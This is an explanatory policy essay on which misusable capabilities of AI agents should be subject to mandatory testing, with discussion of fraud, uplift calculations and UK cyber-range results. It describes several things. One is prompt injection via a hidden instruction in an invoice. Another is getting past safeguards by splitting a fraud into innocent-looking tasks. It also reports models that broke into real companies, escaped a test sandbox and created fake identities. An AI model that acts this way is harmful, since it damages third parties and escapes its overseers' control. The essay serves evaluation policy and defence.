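# Which misusable capabilities of AI agents should have to be tested, sector by sector and in general agents

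## What does it mean to test an AI agent for a capability that could be misused?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Testing an agent for a misusable capability means finding out how much of a harmful task the agent could carry out for someone who intends harm and, usually, how hard that person would have to work to make the agent do it.

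A man who wants to cheat pensioners by posing as their bank can have a chatbot explain how such frauds work and perhaps draft the first letter. He still has to open accounts to receive the money, find victims, write to each of them, answer the ones who hesitate, and move the payments on before anyone freezes them. An agent with the right access could do all of that for a few hundred victims at a time, and he would no longer need the patience or most of the skill.

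CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws the same contrast for hacking: a program that carries out an intrusion on its own is more of an agent than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. CSET found no consensus on a definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. Systems become more agentic as their goals and surroundings grow more complex, as they plan and adapt more independently, and as they act directly instead of through a person. A chatbot is already somewhat more agentic once its maker gives it a mail account, so a tester cannot wait for a company to market its product as an agent.

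Most current agents contain a large language model, a program that companies train on enormous amounts of text and that turns text into more text. A model cannot send a letter or a payment by itself. It needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool is anything the scaffold lets the model operate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, mentions web browsers and a computer interface. A payment service or a telephone line would also count.

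*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how the scaffold passes information to the model and acts on its output. The scaffold gathers e-mails, files and chat messages, labels them with details such as date and source, and gives them to the model as text. It then searches the model's output for commands and executes them. It returns the outcome of each command as new text, the model produces the next command, and the loop runs until the task ends or the scaffold stops it. If a bank's form rejects a date, for example, the scaffold returns the error message, and the model can correct the date in its next attempt.

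The same model can be harmless in one scaffold and dangerous in another. Suppose a shop puts a model behind its help page with a single tool, a search of the returns policy. At worst, it gives a fraudster advice, most of which he could find elsewhere. With a browser, a mail account, a payment service and a memory that keeps two hundred conversations apart, the same model can carry out the fraud. Testing only the help-page version would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do with these other tools.

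Turning a model into an agent can change its behaviour as well as its abilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a bare model's answer to a written question about a situation is unlikely to show how an agent built on that model would act in it, because the agent receives far messier inputs and can take many more actions. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) similarly concludes, from the studies it reviews, that the way a company sets up a model can itself change how safely the model behaves.

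All this makes agents awkward to test. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance on running evaluations from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), does not cover tests of agents, though many of its practices apply to them. Such tests raise extra questions about how reliably the agent performs, how to design the scaffold, and how to configure the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where the agent runs.

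### Misuse, hijacking and unsanctioned behaviour

The fraudster's agent does what its user wants, so this is a case of misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an agent to bring about. Deliberate intent is also the defining element in the draft advice to developers in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024).

In hijacking, an outsider takes over an agent that someone else runs. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the usual method. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as an e-mail, a file or a website. Current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside material into one input, so the model may follow the planted instructions as if they came from its user. For example, a company's bookkeeping agent might open a supplier's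 invoice that contains an instruction to pay a stranger, written in white text on a white background. Testers give the agent a legitimate task and a document with planted instructions, and they count the run as a hijack if the agent completes the attacker's task.

Unsanctioned behaviour is harmful action that an agent takes without anyone asking it to. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a case that Google disclosed in September 2026. During a cybersecurity test, one of Google's Gemini models found information online, guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies as though they were part of the test.

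What follows covers misuse. It discusses hijacking and unsanctioned behaviour only where the same test is also relevant to misuse, which happens more often than the definitions might suggest. For example, testing whether an agent can break into a network helps show both what a criminal could use it to do and what it might do unasked. The test is relevant to both cases because they differ in intent, and it measures only ability.

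### One agent, three tests

Tally is a hypothetical bookkeeping agent, and every number about it is invented. Small firms use it to read their post, keep the ledger, chase late-paying customers, set up new payees and prepare payments. The harmful task is invoice fraud, in which the agent writes to a company in the name of one of its suppliers, announces new bank details, collects the next payment and passes it through several accounts until it is hard to trace.

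A capability test measures what an agent can do when testers push it to do its best at a harmful task. For Tally, they would build a small imitation of the world, with mailboxes, a pretend bank and people or programs playing the companies, and then tell it to commit the fraud. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat a system as having a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, so a refusal doesn't show whether the agent has the capability. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, therefore places such tests at the point when the model is most powerful, typically after it has been trained to follow instructions and before the developer adds safety guardrails.

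The effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test is elicitation. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute lists the methods it uses:

- rewording the instructions;
- adjusting settings, such as the one that governs how varied the output is;
- extra training on the kind of task at issue;
- breaking the safeguards;
- building a better scaffold.

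Letting the model compute for longer before it answers can also help. For Tally, the testers might train the model on a few hundred real fraud letters and add a tool that records which story each company has received.

How hard the testers try matters because an agent's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having a capability, from performance, showing it. If Tally completes the fraud, it evidently has the competence. If it fails, it may lack the competence, or the testers may have given up earlier than a criminal would. In that early account, UK AISI did not claim to get close to the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve. If Tally completes the fraud in six runs out of ten, it counts as dangerous on this test.

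A propensity test measures what an agent tends to do when it has a choice. This time the testers tell Tally to collect £40,000 in overdue bills by Friday, without ordering fraud, and give it both an ordinary reminder letter and a tool that sends demands under a court's letterhead. *PropensityBench* (2025) works roughly this way. It supplies the dangerous capability ready-made, so that the result reflects the agent's choice and not its skill, and it sends messages that raise the pressure while the task remains undone. Tally never uses the court letterhead in two hundred such runs, so it looks well behaved.

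That result is consistent with the six frauds. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the general example of a system that communicates very well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate, not because it lacks ability.

A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and access limits stop someone determined to misuse an agent. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers the technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a system. The testers now take Tally as customers buy it, with all its safeguards on: the model's trained refusals, a filter that scans outgoing letters, and a daily limit on new payees. They then try to use it for fraud. Tally refuses the plain request every time. The safeguards fail on the second day, when a tester splits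 the job into tasks that each look like bookkeeping (update a letterhead, notify a customer of new bank details, forward a receipt) and the fraud goes through.

Tally is therefore dangerous, well behaved and poorly guarded, and averaging the three verdicts would be meaningless. A company that ran only the propensity test could truthfully advertise two hundred clean runs for an agent that a patient thief can get to commit fraud in two days. Repairing the filter would improve the safeguard verdict but leave the capability unchanged, so anyone who stole the model or found another gap could still use it. If Tally weren't capable enough to complete the fraud, equally weak safeguards would lead to little harm until somebody swapped in a stronger model.

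The capability test and the safeguard test matter most for misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more as systems improve, because a lack of ability will prevent fewer dangerous acts. Their argument is persuasive for unsanctioned behaviour, but a misuser brings the bad intention himself and works to overcome whatever reluctance the developer has trained into the agent. The agent's habits when left alone therefore reveal little about what he can get it to do. The boundary between propensities and safeguards is not sharp, since a trained refusal is both, but in a safeguard test someone is trying to defeat the refusal.

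Propensity results also transfer poorly to new conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a tendency measured on past data can become outdated when an agent may meet an unlimited range of other parties in a changing environment. The less a deployer knows about the conditions in which its agent will work, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

Deciding how to respond to Tally's six frauds in ten requires a threshold, meaning a level of capability that triggers a set response, such as stronger safeguards or no release. For Tally, the threshold might be completing the fraud in more than one run in ten against companies that telephone their suppliers to check. Choosing the level sensibly requires a threat model (a stated account of who would cause which harm, by which steps) and an estimate of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve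 with the agent than with the means they already have.

### Who has to test, and what follows from a result

Three companies are involved in Tally. The developer trained the underlying model. The agent builder combined that model with a scaffold and tools, and sells the product. The deployer, here an accountancy firm, uses Tally under its own authority on its clients' books.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of how EU law handles agents, that developers generally have more expertise and resources, while builders and deployers better understand where the agent will work and what people will do with it. A developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone puts its model in a particular scaffold with particular tools. Tally's developer might run a careful capability test in its own scaffold and never see the payee tool that makes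 Tally useful to a thief.

A duty for any of the three to test can come from law, from an industry standard, or from a company's own safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to the results. These bind to very different degrees. A state can punish a breach of its law. A standard binds those who adopt it, or those whose customers, insurers or regulators insist on it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for instance, sought comments on draft testing practices that organisations would adopt voluntarily. A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can usually change it.

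Testing can also be voluntary. *Trump signs AI executive order amid security fears* (Rozen, June 2026) reported that the US government would ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before public release, though developers could decline.

Calls for "mandatory testing" tend to conflate several duties. A duty to test obliges a company to run the tests. A duty to publish obliges it to disclose what it did or found. A duty to mitigate obliges it to reduce the danger, and a duty to withhold release obliges it to keep the product off the market while the danger remains too high. Any of these can exist without the rest. Under a duty to test alone, Tally's builder could run all three tests, file the results and go on selling. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes a Californian law that makes large AI companies disclose how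 they assess certain grave risks. A company could meet that kind of duty, taken alone, by honestly reporting that it had done little testing. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* lists testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting as distinct requests in OpenAI's September 2026 appeal to Congress for national rules.

Thresholds are the usual way to link a test result to a consequence. In 2023 guidance on frontier AI, the UK government described companies setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are not in place. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result when a launch date is near.

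Somebody still has to interpret the result. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem for safeguard tests and gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Tally's failed safeguard test might call for a better filter, identity checks on buyers, or removing the payee tool from the product, and knowing that a tester got through isn't enough to determine which is needed.

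## How can one decide which capabilities belong on a mandatory list?

A law that required companies to test for "dangerous capabilities" without specifying them would achieve little. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for reporting such capabilities to the US government, and many of the experts interviewed for it independently complained that current definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expected vagueness to lead some companies to report everything for fear of liability, and others to stay silent because they doubted that legal protections covered their reports. A vague duty to test would probably have similar effects, with nervous companies testing for everything badly and less worried ones running only the tests they already run.

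Testing every conceivable capability is impractical because tests cost money and few specialists can run them, so whoever writes the list needs criteria for leaving some capabilities off. Seven are in use: how severe the harm would be, how much uplift the agent gives over existing means, how many people would gain the ability, whether anyone could reverse the harm, whether other defences protect against it, whether a valid test exists, and how much that test costs.

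### What an entry has to name

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It illustrates this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever helps that actor reach it, such as money, expertise, materials or accomplices. Everyone starts with some of the rungs, and an AI system can add others. The height of the gate represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

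How much an AI system adds to the risk of nuclear weapons depends on who uses it. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material, so a private person with its help would still be far from building a bomb. A state that already has scientists, industry and civil reactors may mainly lack knowledge, so the same explanation could help it considerably. If the list entry were only "nuclear weapons", a company could test its agent with novices, find nothing, and never check whether the agent could help such a state.

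The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for avoiding this. The developer writes a threat profile, which is a threat model that also records how far the AI model helps with each step. One capability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign government might both want an agent that finds software flaws, but they would use it differently. The guidance is a second draft, and NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, describes it as voluntary. NIST closed the consultation in March 2025, and the entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step.

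Uplift depends on what one compares the agent with. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to allow for the tools that misusers already have, including existing AI models. That is sensible for one developer deciding about one release, but it would remove a capability from a mandatory list once it became widely available. If ten companies sell equally capable agents, each can truthfully report almost no uplift over the other nine.

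A dated baseline avoids the problem. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, uses one for state weapons programmes: he asks whether AI could bring them up to what a well-resourced team of top experts could do as of 2023. (Tripwire is his word for a threshold.)

How many people gain an ability is a separate question from how much each of them gains. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) focuses on a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, because it would greatly increase the number of people able to make them. Suppose a thousand people want to commit some atrocity and ten of them know how. An agent that makes those ten more efficient doesn't add to their number, but one that brings a fifth of the others up to their level raises it to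 about two hundred.

### Which steps does the agent make easier?

Most serious harms take several steps, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a model may help with only some of them. Suppose the invoice fraud from earlier has five steps, and the third is to convince the victim's clerk that a supplier has new bank details. The table uses invented numbers for a novice's chance of success at each step, alone and with each of three agents. Multiplying across a row gives the chance that the whole plan works.

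| | Find a target | Open an account | Convince the clerk | Collect the payment | Move the money | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.3% |
| Agent helps to convince the clerk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Agent always finds a target | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| Agent helps a little throughout | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 18% |

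An agent that raises the chance of success at the clerk step from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the whole plan's chance of success, because the other four factors stay the same. An agent that always finds targets barely changes the outcome, since the novice could nearly always find them himself, though it might make a more alarming demonstration. The capability to test for is the one that helps with the step most likely to fail. That step depends on the actor. A gang with practised liars but no bank accounts, for example, would gain most from help with the accounts.

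The bottom row matters most for agents. No step's success rate more than doubles, so a tester who examined each step separately might find nothing remarkable, but together the small gains quadruple the overall success rate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore advises looking at groups of capabilities that would let a model carry out a whole attack, as well as at single valuable skills. CSIS describes a real case in which models carried out such a series of steps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their sealed environment, exploited an unknown software flaw, gained higher privileges and moved across systems until they had compromised another company, Hugging Face.

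All these products are correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that people who get through one step are no more or less likely than others to get through the next. Real steps often draw on the same talents. Suppose one novice in five is a gifted liar who always convinces the clerk and collects the payment, while the others never convince the clerk but would collect the payment half the time if they did. The averages for each step are exactly those in the table, but the novices now succeed 7.2% of the time, because everyone who convinces the clerk also collects the payment. If everyone gets the agent that lifts the average for the clerk step to 0.6, success rises to 14.4%. The agent doubles the rate instead of tripling it, since many of the additional people it gets past the clerk fail to collect the payment. Dependence can also reduce success, for example if a letter pushy enough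 to convince the clerk also alerts the bank.

So multiplying the step scores gives a rough guide, and testing the whole plan is better where someone can do it safely. But however the steps depend on one another, a poor result on an unavoidable step is strong evidence that the plan is unlikely to succeed. If the clerk step has only a 20% chance of success even with the agent's help, the whole plan's chance can't exceed 20%, however much the agent helps with other steps.

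### Severity, reversibility and the defences already in place

Karnofsky sets a very high bar for severity. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He ended up with six capabilities:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind;
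- bringing such a state's hacking up to the level of the top intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective;
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

He calls this a sketch, and the damage estimates behind it are informal. He notes that companies had published their own thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

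Such a high bar makes sense for his purpose, because a tripwire can commit a company to delaying a model, and the harm avoided has to outweigh the good the model would have done in the meantime. A duty to test only requires the company to run the test, so the bar for a testing list can be much lower. A legislator who copied Karnofsky's six would leave off capabilities that are well worth testing for. Karnofsky also excludes risks that have quick, cheap remedies, since companies can apply the remedy as soon as the risk looks plausible. A testing list can adopt this exclusion more easily, because the law can require the remedy instead of the test.

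Harms that can't be undone, such as an epidemic, rank higher on the list than harms that sometimes can, such as a payment that a bank can recall. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives particular weight to biological agents that spread from person to person and to those without reliable medical countermeasures. The way a model is released also matters. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it has very little means of getting back the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once people can download them. Testing for a capability might therefore wait for evidence from real use if the developer hosts the model, but it needs to happen before release if the weights will be downloadable.

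Other defences can justify leaving a capability off the list. Controls on dangerous materials may affect the real risk more than anything a model contributes, and an agent that solves the technical problems of a plan but leaves its user without equipment may add little danger. But a list-writer who omits a capability on these grounds is relying on someone else to maintain the defence, and should restore the capability to the list if the defence lapses. A capability's usefulness to defenders is a weaker reason to omit it. CSIS rightly says that evaluations should measure this usefulness, because an agent that finds software flaws also helps people repair them. But usefulness is relevant to deciding how widely to release the agent, and that decision requires the test result.

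### Can anyone test for it, and at what price?

A duty to run a test that nobody knows how to run produces paperwork. For many grave harms the obvious test is out of the question, since no one may build a weapon or defraud real pensioners to see whether an agent can help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes several substitutes:

- a safe stand-in, such as making a harmless organism with similar properties;
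- a single step of the harmful task;
- a different task that needs similar skills;
- a task that experts are confident is easier than the harmful one.

Success on a substitute task proves less about whether an agent could do the harmful task when the two are only loosely connected. An agent that fails the easier substitute would probably fail the harmful task too, but if it passes, the testers need a harder test to find out whether it could do the harmful one.

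The institute therefore advises developers to start with cheap, automated tests that can show a model lacks a dangerous capability, and to pay for more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Karnofsky proposes an end point for this sequence called a limit eval, which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design cheaper tests of the skills a model would need in order to pass the limit eval.

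Cost is therefore seldom a good reason to leave a grave capability off the list. Regulators can limit it by requiring a cheap test of every developer and an expensive one only of those whose agents succeed at the cheap one. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop giving reassurance as models improved, and each improvement since then has pushed more developers towards the expensive tests.

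### Many small harms

The calculation so far has dealt with the chance that one attempt succeeds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes three ways in which a model could increase the harm from cyberattacks, and they apply just as well to fraud. Attainment means that each attempt is more likely to succeed. Automation means that each attacker can make more attempts. Accessibility means that more people can attack. A simple product brings them together:

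expected harm = misusers × attempts by each × chance of success × loss per success

In the institute's example, an agent takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then needs only 80% as much of his time, so he can carry out 25% more attacks, and harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline if nothing else changes.

Agents can have a much larger effect than that by increasing the number of attempts. If the fraudster's success rate stays at 4.3% but an agent raises his attempts from 100 to 10,000, his expected successes rise from about 4 to about 430. A study that compared success rates with and without the agent would find no uplift.

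If a plan to poison a town's water supply has the same five probabilities, and perhaps ten people ever try it, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 36%. An agent that lifts the weakest step from 0.2 to 0.6 raises that chance to 75%. The success rate is the right measure for the poisoning because attempts are few and one success is already a catastrophe. For the fraud, the right measures are how much an attempt costs, how many the agent can run at once, and how often it needs its user's attention. The institute suggests looking for targets that currently pay too little to interest a skilled criminal, since automation could make them worth attacking.

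A list designed around catastrophes, such as a poisoned reservoir, will miss the fraud at more than one point. If each success costs the victim $20,000, the 430 successes come to about $8.6 million. A thousand such fraudsters would take $8.6 billion without any single catastrophic event. The institute itself observes that multiplying impact by likelihood suits rare, grave events but becomes unwieldy for harm spread over many small ones. For that kind of harm, it recommends starting from today's losses and estimating how much the agent would increase them.

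Karnofsky considers fraud at scale but drops it for a different reason. He expects early incidents to lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage grows too great. He may be right about banks, but they would have to achieve a lot. If clerks and banks became wary enough to cut the success rate to a tenth, 10,000 attempts would still yield 43 successes, ten times as many as before the agent. They would have to cut the rate a hundredfold to return to the original number, and the cost of doing so is part of the harm. The institute warns that scaling is rarely so regular. Each additional target may be harder to cheat than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

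A capability should therefore qualify for a mandatory list if it either makes a single catastrophe appreciably more likely or could multiply a common harm until the yearly total is intolerable, even though each instance is small.

### What a fixed list misses

A fair objection to all these criteria is that people who apply them will tend to choose harms that are easy to imagine or measure. Karnofsky's own paper is an example. He chose his persuasion tripwire partly because it seemed particularly well suited to concrete testing, and he left out other kinds of manipulation because few evaluation plans tied them to particular risks. He also kept mostly to capabilities that at least some humans have. He made exceptions, such as finding software flaws far faster than human experts can, but only where he could quantify the capability and sketch a way to measure it.

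The list can also be skewed toward capabilities that are easy to measure. Hacking happens on computers, so testers can often observe it directly and score it automatically. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes such tests as less mature for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. If legislators required a well-established test for every entry, the list would cover a lot of hacking and very little deception. Even good tests simplify, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, notes that research benchmarks cannot capture the complexities of the real world.

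The best reply is to keep the fixed list and require an open-ended search beside it. The institute suggests giving experts access to a model while it is still in training, so they can experiment freely and look for unlisted misuses, and it asks developers to plan how they will add new threat profiles. Karnofsky wants a formal exercise to catalogue all plausible threats, with a broad and diverse set of experts. This answers much of the objection, but a duty to search is harder to enforce than a duty to test, because a search has no pass mark and a company could satisfy a careless regulator with a few hours' work and a short memo. The law would have to specify the effort, for instance how many outside experts take part, for how long and with what access, and who decides whether a finding becomes a new entry. An important harm without a valid test could go on the list provisionally, with an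 obligation to help develop such a test.

Experts will also tend to look for the kinds of misuse their training has taught them to expect. Criminals will try things that no panel of virologists and security engineers would think of, and the people writing the list can learn about those only if someone is obliged to report them. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024), a think tank's response to the first draft of the institute's guidance, asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of several agents.

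## Which cyber capabilities should be tested, and what more do power, water and transport need?

A break-in at a company normally takes several stages, and an agent can be excellent at one of them and useless at the next. "Hacking" would therefore be as poor a list entry as "nuclear weapons". Six capabilities deserve entries of their own:

- finding flaws in software or equipment;
- turning a flaw into working access;
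- moving through a network from the first machine to the valuable ones;
- stealing or destroying data;
- poisoning shared software, so that everyone who installs it lets the attacker in;
- running many attacks at once.

### What a test of each capability measures

A common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which an agent must exploit a security weakness to retrieve hidden text. These puzzles are cheap and simple to score, but they are nearly too easy for the best models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. By April 2026, UK AISI had found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

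A test with planted flaws overstates an agent's ability to find flaws, because the agent knows there is something to find. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams used AI systems to search software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. The finalists found 54 and repaired 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. An agent searching real software doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, so the security firm Irregular tests agents on real software and hardware with nothing planted in it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each of the first three levels. Astra did better on hard challenges than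 on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what an agent finds difficult.

A puzzle can also understate the danger, because it offers only one target, while a criminal who only wants money can try a hundred and exploit any they manage to break into. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking into each of a hundred independent targets has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one.

A test of whether an agent can turn a flaw into access should check that its attack works against the target as the owner has set it up. Machines built as puzzles often lack the protections of real ones, so results on them overstate the agent's ability. Many real break-ins use a published flaw that the victim hasn't fixed yet. A useful test would therefore also time how long an agent takes to get from the announcement of a flaw to working access, since defenders have roughly that long to install the fix.

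Moving through a network is the stage of an attack that puzzles test worst. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two contests in 2025. In one, agents could do all the work on their own machines, and four of them solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. In the other, many tasks required interacting with outside machines, and the best agent solved 20 of 62. The second contest's tasks were also harder, and the teams had designed most of the agents to run locally, so the drop reflects the scaffolds as much as the models.

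A puzzle score can be a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a long attack. If an agent succeeds at any single step 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attack, it will complete a 32-step attack in 19% of its attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it will complete 92%. The same puzzle score is therefore consistent with either result, depending on whether anyone notices the failed tries.

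Stealing data is technically easy once an agent controls the right machines. A test of this measures whether the agent can recognise the important data and get it out. Destroying data on an office network hardly needs a separate test, because anyone with full administrative control can delete it, but it is worth scoring whether the victim's backups survive.

Poisoning shared software is different because one success reaches everybody who installs the result. The test has to measure whether an agent can get a harmful change accepted, including by the people who maintain the software, so a puzzle with no people in it is not enough. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security vendor Socket highlights independent tests in which GPT-6 Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities. Socket presents this as bad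 behaviour by the model, but it is also relevant to misuse because a criminal could ask for the same thing.

Puzzle scores say nothing about running many attacks at once, which needs the same measures of cost, scale and human attention as mass fraud.

### The UK's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or agents can rehearse attacks. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. The agent starts with a foothold on the network and has to reach a protected database and extract the data. This takes 32 steps across four sections of the network and about 20 machines, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that testers group the steps into nine milestones, so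 an incomplete run still gets a score. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on industrial equipment. A third, Zero Energy, is the hardest that UK AISI has reported on, and its results appeared on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Range | Complete runs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none (16 steps on average) | April 2026 |
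| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
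| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The April figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the May figures from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* records that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs in an earlier round. Differences of this size mean little, because a model that truly succeeds half the time would complete three or fewer of ten runs about one time in six, and six or more about three times in eight. Such chance variation can't explain the step from none to all on Zero Energy.

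UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy has stronger network security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for its administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. The models received one goal, administrative control of the research section, and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

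UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete another range, The Last Ones, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported. That model never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time. A range can be used to distinguish between models' abilities for perhaps a generation or two, so a law that named a particular range would soon require companies to run a test that every new model passes. It would be better for the law to describe the kind of network (hardened, with no planted route) and have a technical body replace the range as models catch up.

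### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automatic protection but has nobody watching. UK AISI also had to turn off one set of Windows protections that clashed with the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The network has no cloud services or real users. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login. The next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

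Even so, UK AISI wants people to read the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is right about what the models can do on this network, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering could each improve their performance. But the result isn't a floor on how they would do against a real company with a competent security team. Retries that have no consequences on a silent range might get an agent caught there, and fifteen hours would give the team a long time to notice it.

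Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

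A mandatory test should therefore include a range with defenders in it and score the agent by how far it gets before somebody notices. UK AISI has said it is adding active defences. Until it reports results with them, the ranges can't show how much of an agent's success depends on the absence of defenders.

### How fast the feasible tasks are getting longer

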